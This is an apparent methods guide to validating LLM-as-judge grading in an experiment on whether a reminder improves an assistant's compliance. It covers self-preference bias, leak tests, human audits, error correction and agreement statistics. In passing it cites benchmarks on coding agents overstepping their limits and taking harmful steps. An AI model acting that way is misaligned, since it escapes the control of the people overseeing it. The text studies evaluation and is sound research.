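where *b*(*c*) is how well family *c* does with all judges and *g*(*j*, *c*) is the extra support it gets from judge *j*. The *b* terms sum to zero across the four families, so the other three average −*b*(*f*)/3. The *g* terms sum to zero across families and across judges in the same way. Comparing a judge's support for its own family *f* with its support for the other three therefore gives 4/3 × (*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)), which mixes quality with bias.

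The corrected estimator keeps the candidate family fixed and changes the judge. For Qwen, it measures how much more support Qwen gets from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges. Candidate quality is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves 4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*). The table gives support in per cent and differences in percentage points.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Corrected lift | Uncorrected comparison |
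|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, but the uncorrected comparison makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The preference remained when the researchers controlled for quality using labels from two human annotators.

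Familiarity may explain part of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They found this text easier to predict, and accounting for predictability reduced the same-family coefficient in a regression by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make text both more predictable and better liked. The judges also reversed 55.4% of their choices when the order of the two responses changed. Each reversed choice counts as half for each side, which can hide some of the preference.

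Other studies give reason for caution about how general this is. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge may choose its own answer to a question it can't solve because it judges such questions badly. When they compared these votes with the judge's votes on another model's answers to such questions, only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that a GPT judge and a Gemini judge didn't consistently favor models from their own families. On one of its two measures, though, each judge scored its own family 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did.

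A judge's preference for its own model family is a smaller problem in the reminder experiment than in a ranking of models. The same assistant wrote the replies in both arms, so a judge from its family would probably score both too high. The problem grows if the arms use different models, or if the reminder makes the replies more like the judge's own writing. Using a judge from another family avoids most of the risk with few drawbacks.

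### Testing for leaks

The team can test its blinding by asking another model to guess the arm from exactly the input the judge receives. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) did something similar with clinical trial descriptions that were supposed to conceal the treatment. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each description and guessed the drug's class and mechanism. A judge then compared the guess with the true treatment and with the treatment from a randomly chosen trial, to show how often a guess would match by chance.

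For the reminder experiment, the team takes 200 spare replies from each arm, describes both arms to the guessing model, and asks it which arm each reply came from. Random guessing would usually be right on 45% to 55% of the 400 replies. If the model is right on 62%, the input clearly contains information about the arm, but some of that information is just the effect of the reminder.

A model could guess "with the reminder" whenever a reply complies and "without" whenever it doesn't. At the true compliance rates, it would be right on 140 of the 200 replies with the reminder and 80 of the 200 without it, or 55% overall. Blinding can't prevent this, because the judge has to determine whether the reply complies.

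The team can separate the two by repeating the test on compliant replies only. First, a person who can't see the key labels the 400 replies for compliance, and the team then takes 120 compliant ones from each arm. If the model's success falls to about 50%, it was probably relying on compliance. If it stays near 60%, something else reveals the arm, such as length or a stock phrase, and the team should read the correct guesses to find it. The team may be able to remove some clues, such as a formatting difference introduced during export.

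Letting the model answer "don't know" makes the result harder to interpret. In one arm of a trial described in *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine*, 11 patients guessed their treatment correctly, 2 guessed wrongly and 17 were uncertain. Excluding the uncertain patients gives an index of unblinding of (11 − 2)/13 = 0.69, while including them gives (11 − 2)/30 = 0.30. The team should choose the answer format and the formula before running the test.

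A success rate above chance shows that the judge could have recognised the arm, but not that it did or that its verdicts changed as a result. The guessing model was told that there were two arms and asked to tell them apart, whereas the judge was asked only to look for advice. A rate near chance doesn't prove that the blinding worked either, because the judge's verdicts may be affected by a clue that the guessing model missed.

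The team can test whether knowing the arm would affect the judge's verdicts by naming an arm in the prompt. The judge grades 100 spare replies twice, once with a line saying that the assistant had received the reminder and once with a line saying that it had not, regardless of which is true. If about 3 verdicts change, as many as when the team repeated the same prompt, a leak is unlikely to have distorted the effect much. If 15 change, and most of those replies pass only when the prompt says there was a reminder, the team needs to remove the clues it found or choose a judge that is less easily influenced.

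## Testing the judge against human labels and fixing its settings

A judge that can't tell which arm a reply came from may still grade many replies wrongly. To learn how often it is right, the team needs a human audit, in which people grade some of the same replies by the same criterion. The audit should test the verdict the team will use, which for Judge A, the team's first judge, is the majority of three votes on each reply.

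### Drawing the sample

Suppose Judge A passed 244 of the 400 replies written without the reminder and 278 of the 400 written with it. The team can't label all 800, so it labels a sample from each arm. It samples both because the reminder changes how the assistant writes, and a judge that is accurate on one arm's replies may be less accurate on the other's.

Within each arm, the team samples the judge's passes and fails separately and takes a larger share of the fails. This matters most when compliance is high. If 90% of replies complied, a random sample of 100 would contain only about 10 violations, and one changed label would move the estimate of specificity by about 10 percentage points. The sample still needs plenty of passes, because the violations the judge missed are found only among them.

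In the arm without the reminder, the team labels a quarter of the passes and half of the fails:

| Judge A's verdict | Replies | Labelled | People say compliant | People say non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 244 | 61 | 57 | 4 |
| Fail | 156 | 78 | 6 | 72 |

Unweighted, these labels give a sensitivity of 57/63 (90%) and a specificity of 72/76 (95%). Both figures are misleading because replies the judge failed make up 56% of the sample but only 39% of the arm. To correct for this, the team counts each labelled reply that the judge passed as four replies and each one it failed as two. This gives 228 correct passes, 16 wrong passes, 12 wrong fails and 144 correct fails, so sensitivity is 228/240 (95%) and specificity is 144/160 (90%). Without reweighting, the team would have thought Judge A was better at recognising violations than compliance, when the opposite is true.

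Sampling the other arm in the same way brings the total to about 270 labelled replies. The raters should not see the judge's verdicts or the key to the arms, since either could influence their labels. Drawing the sample requires both, so a program should do it. The raters receive the replies in random order, with the user's messages and Draft 3.

Two people separately label every reply. They then discuss their differences, or a third person settles them, and the result is the human label. The team keeps the two original sets of labels because they show how often people disagree about this criterion. If two careful people agree on 90% of replies, nobody should expect the judge to agree with either of them on 99%.

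### Two published audits

Koc and colleagues audited the judge that grades everyday tasks in ShellBench. They sampled 290 of its verdicts by type of criterion and by verdict, and annotators graded the same items without seeing the judge's verdicts. Twelve items had no usable human label. On the other 278, the judge agreed with the annotators 89.9% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.75. The annotators confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails.

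When the items are grouped by human label instead, the judge passed 186 of the 202 that people passed (92%) and failed 64 of the 76 that people failed (84%). These rates are its sensitivity and specificity in this sample, where it passed 71% of the items, and they would differ in a set with another mix of verdicts. If the judge passed 90% of all items, and its passes and fails were right as often as in the sample, its sensitivity would be 98% but its specificity only 59%. Specificity would fall because wrong passes, though a small share of all passes, would be numerous compared with the few correct fails.

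Like a ban on unrequested advice, ShellBench's safety criteria check that a model avoided something, in this case a harmful or prohibited step by an agent. People confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes on these criteria but only 10 of its 17 fails. With so few fails, the true share that people would confirm could be from about 36% to 78%. A team that relies on a similar judge should read some of its fails before reporting a violation rate.

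*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and repair flaws in proposals for changes to large software projects. Three models each grade every criterion three times, and the majority of the nine verdicts decides. To audit the judges, two people labelled 852 pairs of response and criterion without seeing the judges' verdicts or each other's labels. They agreed on 89.6% of the pairs. A single judge verdict agreed with a single person's label 89.9% of the time on average, so by this measure a judge was as good as a second person.

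Nearly all the judges' errors were too strict, however. The two people passed 27.7% and 32.3% of the pairs, while the panel of nine verdicts passed 22.4%. On the 763 pairs where the two people agreed, the panel differed from them 32 times, each time failing a pair that both people had passed. The published figures imply that both people passed about 211 pairs, so the panel's sensitivity on the agreed pairs was about 85% and its specificity was 100%. The judges' prompt may explain some of this strictness, since it allowed no credit for partial coverage and no inference beyond what the response stated.

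In the audit, the two human raters' pass rates differed by 4.6 points on the same material. If one had graded all the replies with the reminder and the other all those without it, this difference would have looked like an effect of the reminder. Both raters should therefore grade replies from both arms. Leaving out items on which people disagree makes a judge look better. The *SLR-Eval* panel matched one person on 92.4% of all pairs and the other on 89.7%, but it matched their shared label on 95.8% of the pairs where they agreed. A team that reports the last figure should also report the other two.

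Overall agreement guarantees little about the accuracy of a measured effect size. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that if a judge agrees with the correct labels on a share *r* of responses, its pass rate can be off by as much as 1 − *r*, which happens when its errors are all wrong passes or all wrong fails. With 90% agreement in each arm, a true effect of 10 points could therefore be measured as anything from −10 to 30 points. The team should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each arm, because a judge may miss most violations. The judge in DriftBench's human audit, for example, caught only 5 of the 30 runs that contained any.

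### Responses written to pass or fail

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers have models write test cases whose correct verdict is known in advance. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEQUOR* for a benchmark that tests whether assistants keep following a user's constraints over 50 turns of conversation. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had two models independently write two answers for each pair, one that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. This produced 2,000 answers. The researchers checked a subset by hand and treated the intended verdicts as correct.

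The four judges tested recognised 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but only 84.9% to 91.1% of the answers that complied. But Wen and colleagues found that on ordinary responses, judges did much worse on violated constraints than on followed ones, partly because violations were rarer.

Two features of the test probably made it easier. A model told to break a constraint is likely to break it plainly, whereas an assistant trying to comply breaks it in a single clause. Canaverde and colleagues also kept only constraints on which three judges all agreed for at least 70% of tasks. This made the constraints less subjective, as intended, but those three judges were among the four they later tested. The specificity they measured is therefore probably higher than it would be on real conversations. Their sensitivity figures may be too low, because a model asked to satisfy a constraint sometimes fails,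 and a judge that correctly reports the failure is marked wrong unless someone has corrected the label.

Written cases are still useful as a first check. The team could take 50 compliant replies and insert an unrequested tip into each, wording half the tips as advice ("you should descale it twice a year") and half as facts about other people ("most owners descale theirs twice a year"). If Judge A misses many of these, the team can revise the criterion's wording before paying for human labels. If it catches them all, the team still doesn't know how well it detects advice that the assistant writes on its own.

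### Whether the judge could replace a rater

For some criteria, even experts disagree so much that one "correct" label means little. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, faced this problem with exam cases in German law. Three reviewers independently marked each of 45 solutions out of 100, and the highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The researchers therefore asked whether the judge could take the place of one of the reviewers. They used the alt-test, a method that Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, which works as follows:

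1. Set one reviewer aside.
2. For each solution that this reviewer marked, check whether the judge's mark or the reviewer's is closer to the marks of the remaining reviewers.
3. Compare how often each of them is closer. The judge wins against this reviewer if its share is significantly higher than the reviewer's share minus an allowance, here 15 percentage points. The allowance reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person.
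4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, won against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, so it passed. On AI-written solutions, it won against none. Its average mark was within half a point of the reviewers' average on both kinds of solution, so comparing averages would not have revealed the difference.

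Both results are uncertain. A judge wins against a reviewer only if the difference is statistically significant, so even a good judge might fail with only 15 AI-written solutions. However, the judge's marks also correlated less well with the reviewers' on those solutions (0.64, compared with 0.76). On the human-written solutions, the 95% interval for the share of reviewers it won against ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the pass a promising direction, not an established result.

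The alt-test also works with pass-or-fail verdicts. It compares how often the judge matches the remaining raters with how often the excluded rater does. The team would need a third rater, because excluding one of two would leave a single person's opinion as the standard. Passing the test would show that the judge is about as good as another rater, but it would not give the team the sensitivity and specificity it needs to correct its results.

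### Correcting the measured compliance rate

If the team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true compliance rate. Let *θ* be the true rate. The judge passes a share of the compliant responses equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the non-compliant ones equal to 1 − specificity, so

observed rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

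Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives

observed rate = *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and solving for *θ* gives

***θ* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).**

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The table applies it to Judge A, which has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 in both arms.

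| | Without the reminder | With the reminder | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 61% | 69.5% | 8.5 points |
| Calculation | (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 | (0.695 − 0.10) / 0.85 | 8.5 / 0.85 |
| Corrected rate | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

Judge A's pass rate is 1 point too high without the reminder, because there are more violations for it to pass by mistake, and half a point too low with the reminder, because there are more compliant replies for it to fail by mistake. When a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.85 here. The judge's errors make the effect look smaller, but they cannot reverse it unless the judge does worse than chance.

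The correction depends on the audit's estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the team had estimated specificity at 0.85 instead of 0.90, the corrected rates would be 57.5% and 68.1%, and the effect 10.6 points. An error in specificity therefore changes the compliance rates more than the difference between them. The formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, and it fails for a judge that passes everything, because the denominator is then zero. It can also return impossible values, such as a compliance rate of −2.4% if Judge A passed only 8% of a set of replies.

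Correcting the effect also widens its interval. With 400 replies per arm and the arms treated as independent, the 95% interval for the observed effect is 8.5 points plus or minus 6.6. Dividing by 0.85 gives 10 plus or minus 7.7, but this still treats sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. To account for the uncertainty in the audit, the team can repeatedly draw random samples from the labelled replies and from the 800 verdicts, redo the whole calculation for each draw, and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

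### How many human labels a judge can save

A second method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the responses, and the judge grades all of them. The estimate is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled responses plus the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on the labelled ones. If Judge A passes 61% of the unlabelled replies, and in a labelled sample of 100 it passes 61 while people pass 60, the estimate is 61% − 1% = 60%. The estimate is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, provided the labelled sample is random or the team reweights it. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they match the human labels poorly. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

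The method reduces the number of human labels needed when the judge's verdicts correlate well with them. With Judge A, 100 labels in the arm without the reminder, plus verdicts on the other 300 replies, give about the same precision as 220 labels without a judge. The 95% interval for the reminder's effect is about 9 points either way with 100 labels in each arm and the judge's verdicts. It would be 13 points with those labels alone and 6.6 with all 800 replies labelled.

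Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on this saving. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels, no unbiased method can make one label worth more than 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels, however many responses the judge grades. This limit applies to methods that use only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the prompts. They also showed that *ρ*² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with the correct labels is no higher than the score of the model it is grading, so such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. In their tests on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, the factor was above 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, but the limit is a theorem, so it also holds for newer models.

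The model's score here is its compliance rate, so the limit applies when compliance is high. At 60% compliance, Judge A agrees with the correct labels 93% of the time, and each label could be worth up to 3.7 labels used without the judge. At 95% compliance, it agrees 94.75% of the time, just below the compliance rate, and each label could be worth at most 1.7. The judge is less useful when violations are rare, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same. Dorner and colleagues mention exceptions, such as tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

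### When accuracy differs between the arms

Correcting both arms with the same sensitivity and specificity assumes that the judge is equally accurate in both, which an audit of ordinary size can't confirm. Suppose a less accurate judge has a specificity of 0.90 in both arms, but a sensitivity of 0.80 without the reminder and 0.72 with it, perhaps because the reminder leads the assistant to write stiff sentences that read like instructions. The judge will then pass 52% of the replies without the reminder and 53.4% of those with it, a difference of 1.4 points when the true effect is 10.

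For a 95% interval around the 8-point fall in sensitivity to exclude zero, the number of truly compliant replies that people must label in each arm is about

1.96² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.08² = 217.

The two terms in brackets are the variances of a single verdict in each arm. About 220 compliant replies per arm is only just enough, because the observed fall would vary from sample to sample and the interval would still include zero about half the time. To detect the fall four times out of five, the team would need about 440 per arm, but the whole experiment has only 240 compliant replies in one arm and 280 in the other. With 65 per arm, roughly the number in the team's audit, the interval would extend about 15 points either way.

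If the audit finds no significant difference in accuracy between the arms, the team should publish the counts for each arm and state how large a difference the audit could have missed, rather than write that the judge was equally accurate in both. It can also estimate the effect by using prediction-powered inference separately for each arm, which doesn't assume equal accuracy but gives a wider interval. If that estimate is far from the corrected one, unequal accuracy is one possible reason.

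### Fixing the judge configuration

The audit's results apply only to the combination of model version, prompt, settings and parsing rules that produced the judge's verdicts, so the team should fix all of these before drawing the audit sample. If the judge is too inaccurate, the team can revise the prompt on spare replies, but must then regrade both arms and audit the new configuration on replies it did not use for the revision.

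Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested these choices across 60 judge configurations, combining ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges were given the correct answers to 600 difficult exam questions and decided whether other answers to them were correct. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and was never below 92.7%. It was high partly because the researchers took the judges' shared verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the configurations agreed, and decided only the other 47 items by hand.

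The kinds of error varied much more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. Leniency was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Switching models changed it by up to 56.1 percentage points. Lowering reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

These shifts affect only the judge's errors, so they change the pass rate little when the judge is accurate. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 items. With the shortest prompt, about 17 of them would be wrong passes and 4 wrong fails. With the longest, about 11 would be wrong passes and 10 wrong fails, which would lower the pass rate by only 2 points. If the judge were wrong on 10% of items, the same shift in leniency would lower the pass rate by nearly 6 points. That is more than half of the reminder's effect, so a team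 that improved its judge prompt after grading one arm could produce or hide much of the result.

Some judges grade more strictly than others even when they rank systems alike. When Nagl and colleagues had six judges mark the same AI-written legal solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 58% of them and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88%, but the order of the 12 systems barely changed from judge to judge. A published pass rate therefore means little unless the researchers name the judge, and a team can't compare its rate with an older one from a different judge.

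A newer judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the responses the same and changed only the judge. It used four sets of human-labelled judgments, three of which asked which of two responses was better. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion one raised accuracy on one set from 46.3% to 61.7%. But accuracy didn't change significantly between successive releases of MiniMax M2 on any of the three sets that compared pairs, and no judge was best on all four sets. A new release alone isn't a good reason for a team to replace its judge halfway through a study.

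### Unreadable outputs and what to record

The program that turns a judge's answer into a verdict sometimes can't read the answer. The judge may refuse, run out of output tokens or write something like "mostly absent". How the program handles these cases affects the results. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated before deciding. If the program couldn't read a judge's first answer, it recorded a vote for response A, and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 31.7 points, but the researchers hadn't saved the raw answers, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from these rules.

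Unreadable output can affect one arm more than the other. Suppose Judge A's output is unreadable for 24 replies without the reminder and 4 with it, because longer replies make it run out of tokens more often. If the program counts these as fails, the measured effect is 11.5 points. If it counts them as passes, the effect is 6.5 points. If every output had been readable, the effect would have been 8.5 points. The team should instead repeat the same call a fixed number of times, leave the verdict missing if the output is still unreadable, and report the number of missing verdicts in each arm. It can then report the effect with all missing verdicts counted as passes and again with all counted as fails.

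Nagl and colleagues published a useful example of a configuration record. For each judge, it lists the model's identifier, the date of the run, the temperature, the output limit, and the permitted and actual number of retries. The providers returned no version number for these models, so the date was the only indication of which version had answered. The team's record could look like this:

| Item | What to record |
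|---|---|
| Model | provider, exact identifier, any version number returned, and the dates of the first and last calls |
| Prompt | the full text, including Draft 3 and the order of the parts |
| Settings | temperature, reasoning effort and output limit |
| Votes | three per reply, with the majority as the verdict |
| Parsing | "present" on the last line is a fail, "absent" is a pass, and the quotation must appear in the reply |
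| Invalid outputs | the number of retries allowed, the rule after the last one, and the number of invalid outputs in each arm |
| Raw outputs | every answer from the judge, including those the program could not read |
| Human audit | how the team drew the sample, what the raters saw, both raters' original labels, and the counts for each arm |

A provider can change a model without changing its name. To notice this, the team can keep 100 spare replies and regrade them at the start and end of every grading run. When the team reran Draft 3 on the same replies, about 3 verdicts changed, so 12 changes would be a warning. If the provider withdraws the model, the team has to regrade both arms with a new one. It can reuse the human labels to measure the new judge's sensitivity and specificity, because they describe the replies and not the judge. The weights also stay the same, because they reflect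 how the team drew the sample from the old judge's passes and fails.

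## Adding a second judge and measuring agreement

The human audit covers about 270 of the 800 replies. For the others, the team relies on Judge A alone, so a quirk in how that model reads the criterion could affect the result unnoticed. A second judge, Judge B, can regrade every reply cheaply and show which verdicts depend on the choice of model. It can't show which verdicts are right, so the team still needs the human labels.

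### Choosing Judge B

Judge B should come from a different model family. Judges tend to favour text from their own family, and two models from one developer probably share training data and therefore make some of the same mistakes. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models handle long patient records, used Claude Haiku 4.5 as its main judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its second, so the two may agree partly because they come from the same developer.

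A high rank on a published benchmark is a weak reason to choose a judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. A team learns more by trying two or three candidate judges on spare replies that people have labelled.

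The second judge should use a different model but keep the same criterion, input, number of votes and everything else. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, the second judge used the same prompt, rubric and grading code as the first, but it ran in different software and with different limits on which files it could open. The paper therefore describes its comparison as one between judge configurations, which can't isolate the effect of the model's vendor.

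The team should choose Judge B before it sees any results by arm. Otherwise, it could try four second judges and report only the one that best supports its conclusion. It should report Judge B's results even if the human labels later show that Judge B is the worse judge.

### Regrading everything or a sample

At the prices given earlier, regrading all 800 replies with three votes each costs about $1 with GPT-5.6 Luna or $10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the team regrades them all. For long agent records, where each call costs far more, a team may have to regrade only a sample.

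The sample should be random within each arm. If the judges agree on about 80% of replies, the 95% interval for that figure is about ±4 points with 400 replies and ±8 points with 100. As in the human audit, the sample needs both passes and fails, and the team has to reweight the results if it oversamples the fails.

*Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 submissions, three or four from each agent. For each agent, the sample included up to two submissions that had passed the integrity check, and it excluded any whose files exceeded 5 GB. This covers every agent at a reasonable cost, but agreement on this sample could differ from agreement on all the submissions.

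### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose two judges grade 1,000 responses to an instruction that a model rarely breaks.

| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| First judge passes | 950 | 20 |
| First judge fails | 20 | 10 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which both give the same verdict:

*p*ₒ = (950 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.96.

Two judges that pass nearly everything will agree often even if their verdicts are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the judges pass shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the responses, the agreement expected by chance is

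*p*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

and kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

**κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).**

Both judges pass 97% here, so *p*ₑ = 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418 and κ = 0.0182 / 0.0582 = 0.31.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently, replacing *p*ₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two pass rates. That term is never above 0.5 and shrinks as one verdict becomes rare. Here it is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582, so AC1 = (0.96 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.96.

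The same verdicts therefore give a coefficient of 0.31 or 0.96. Results like this are common when failures are rare. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduced DriftBench. In that benchmark, code checkers agreed with the judge on 96.3% of pairs, but kappa was 0.16.

### Which coefficient to believe

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and some conclude that kappa is the problem. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. Raw agreement on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities was 0.84, while kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues recommend always using AC1. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because most of its items have the same label.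 It reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement, minus one.

But the low kappa in the clinical trials example also points to a real problem. One evaluator found four community trials, another found none and the third found six. Anyone who needed a list of community trials would have received a different one from each evaluator, despite the AC1 of 0.88.

AC1 can also be high when the judges' verdicts are unrelated. If each of two judges fails a random 3% of responses, they agree on about 94%. Kappa is then zero, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.94.

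A kappa near zero needs investigation, even when there is an innocent explanation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human annotators on whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high raw agreement because one label is rare. That may be right, but a useless judge can produce the same values. If people find 10 violations among 1,000 responses, and a judge misses all of them and flags 10 harmless responses instead, raw agreement is 98% and AC1 is 0.98, and only the kappa of −0.01 shows that the judge is useless.

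Kappa depends on the proportion of replies that comply as well as on the judges. Suppose Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, Judge B has 0.80 and 0.95, and their errors are independent given whether a reply complies. If 60% of replies comply, kappa is 0.61. If 95% comply, the same two judges have a kappa of 0.21, although raw agreement falls only from 80.6% to 77.5%. A team therefore can't set a minimum kappa that suits every study.

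Other reliability coefficients have the same weakness. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) computed KR-20, which measures how consistently checklist items rank responses. It was nearly the same for a judge that was wrong 4.7% of the time (0.5223) as for verdicts known to contain no errors (0.5231). In simulations with that error rate, changing only how much the responses varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, which requires known correct answers.

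Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main figure to report. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges' raw agreement with human labels exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. If three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from people and judges using ties differently. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averaged about 10 points. Anyone comparing the two measures should check that they cover the same items.

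Two agreement coefficients can change in opposite directions. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 to judge whether advice from several models had lost sight of the user's goal. Between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of one Mistral model, kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.48 while AC1 rose from 0.78 to 0.87. Across all models, GPT-4.1 flagged 30.9% of responses and Kimi-K2 flagged 20.4%. According to the paper, this imbalance mechanically lowers kappa. It also reflects real disagreement, because the judges must differ on at least 10.5% of responses.

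A study should therefore print the four counts for each arm, followed by each judge's pass rate, raw agreement and kappa. Readers can use the counts to calculate AC1 or any other agreement statistic, and to see how often the judges agreed on the rare verdict. In the table of 1,000 responses, each judge failed 30, and the other judge also failed only 10 of those. A team can learn more about how well the judges detect violations from these counts than from the kappa of 0.31 or the raw agreement of 0.96.

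### Severity that a correlation hides

Some studies report the correlation between judges' scores, which ignores any constant difference in severity. If one judge scores three replies 8, 6 and 4, and another scores them 5, 3 and 1, the correlation is 1. But with a pass mark of 5, the first judge passes two replies and the second passes one.

Two judges can correlate about equally well with human scores and still differ widely in how harshly they grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study whose hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a difference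 of 219 points, although their correlations were 0.50 and 0.53.

The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and may be too high or too low. That would shift every judge's severity equally, leaving the 219 points unchanged. In four sets of English essays, two trained people had marked each essay. Their average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' differed by 15% to 33%. Part of that contrast comes from comparing the harshest and most lenient of 11 judges with a single pair of people. After Sunkavalli adjusted for this, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

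A judge's severity matters most when scores become passes and fails. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on the human scores but failed on those of the strictest cheap judge. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the judge's average offset and removed it. Wrong fails fell to 10% of all essays, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction could not fix disagreements about which essays were better.

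With pass-or-fail verdicts, the difference between the judges' pass rates shows how much stricter one is than the other. It also limits how often they can agree. Without the reminder, Judge A passes 244 of the 400 replies and Judge B passes 200, so they must disagree on at least 44, and their agreement can't exceed 89%.

### When judges share mistakes

Two judges that pass every reply agree perfectly but catch no violations. More realistic judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Among the 400 replies without the reminder, Judge A makes 28 errors (12 wrong fails and 16 wrong passes) and Judge B makes 56 (48 wrong fails and 8 wrong passes). The table compares two ways these errors could overlap.

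| | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that both judges grade wrongly | about 3 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80.6% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1% | 5.6% |

Each judge is equally accurate in both columns. The higher agreement in the right-hand column comes entirely from shared errors, which make an agreed verdict less trustworthy.

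The human audit, which found 10 errors by Judge A in this arm, can help distinguish the two cases. Judge B should repeat one or two of those errors if the judges' errors are independent, and about eight if they overlap as much as possible. The team can count the repeated errors without any new labels.

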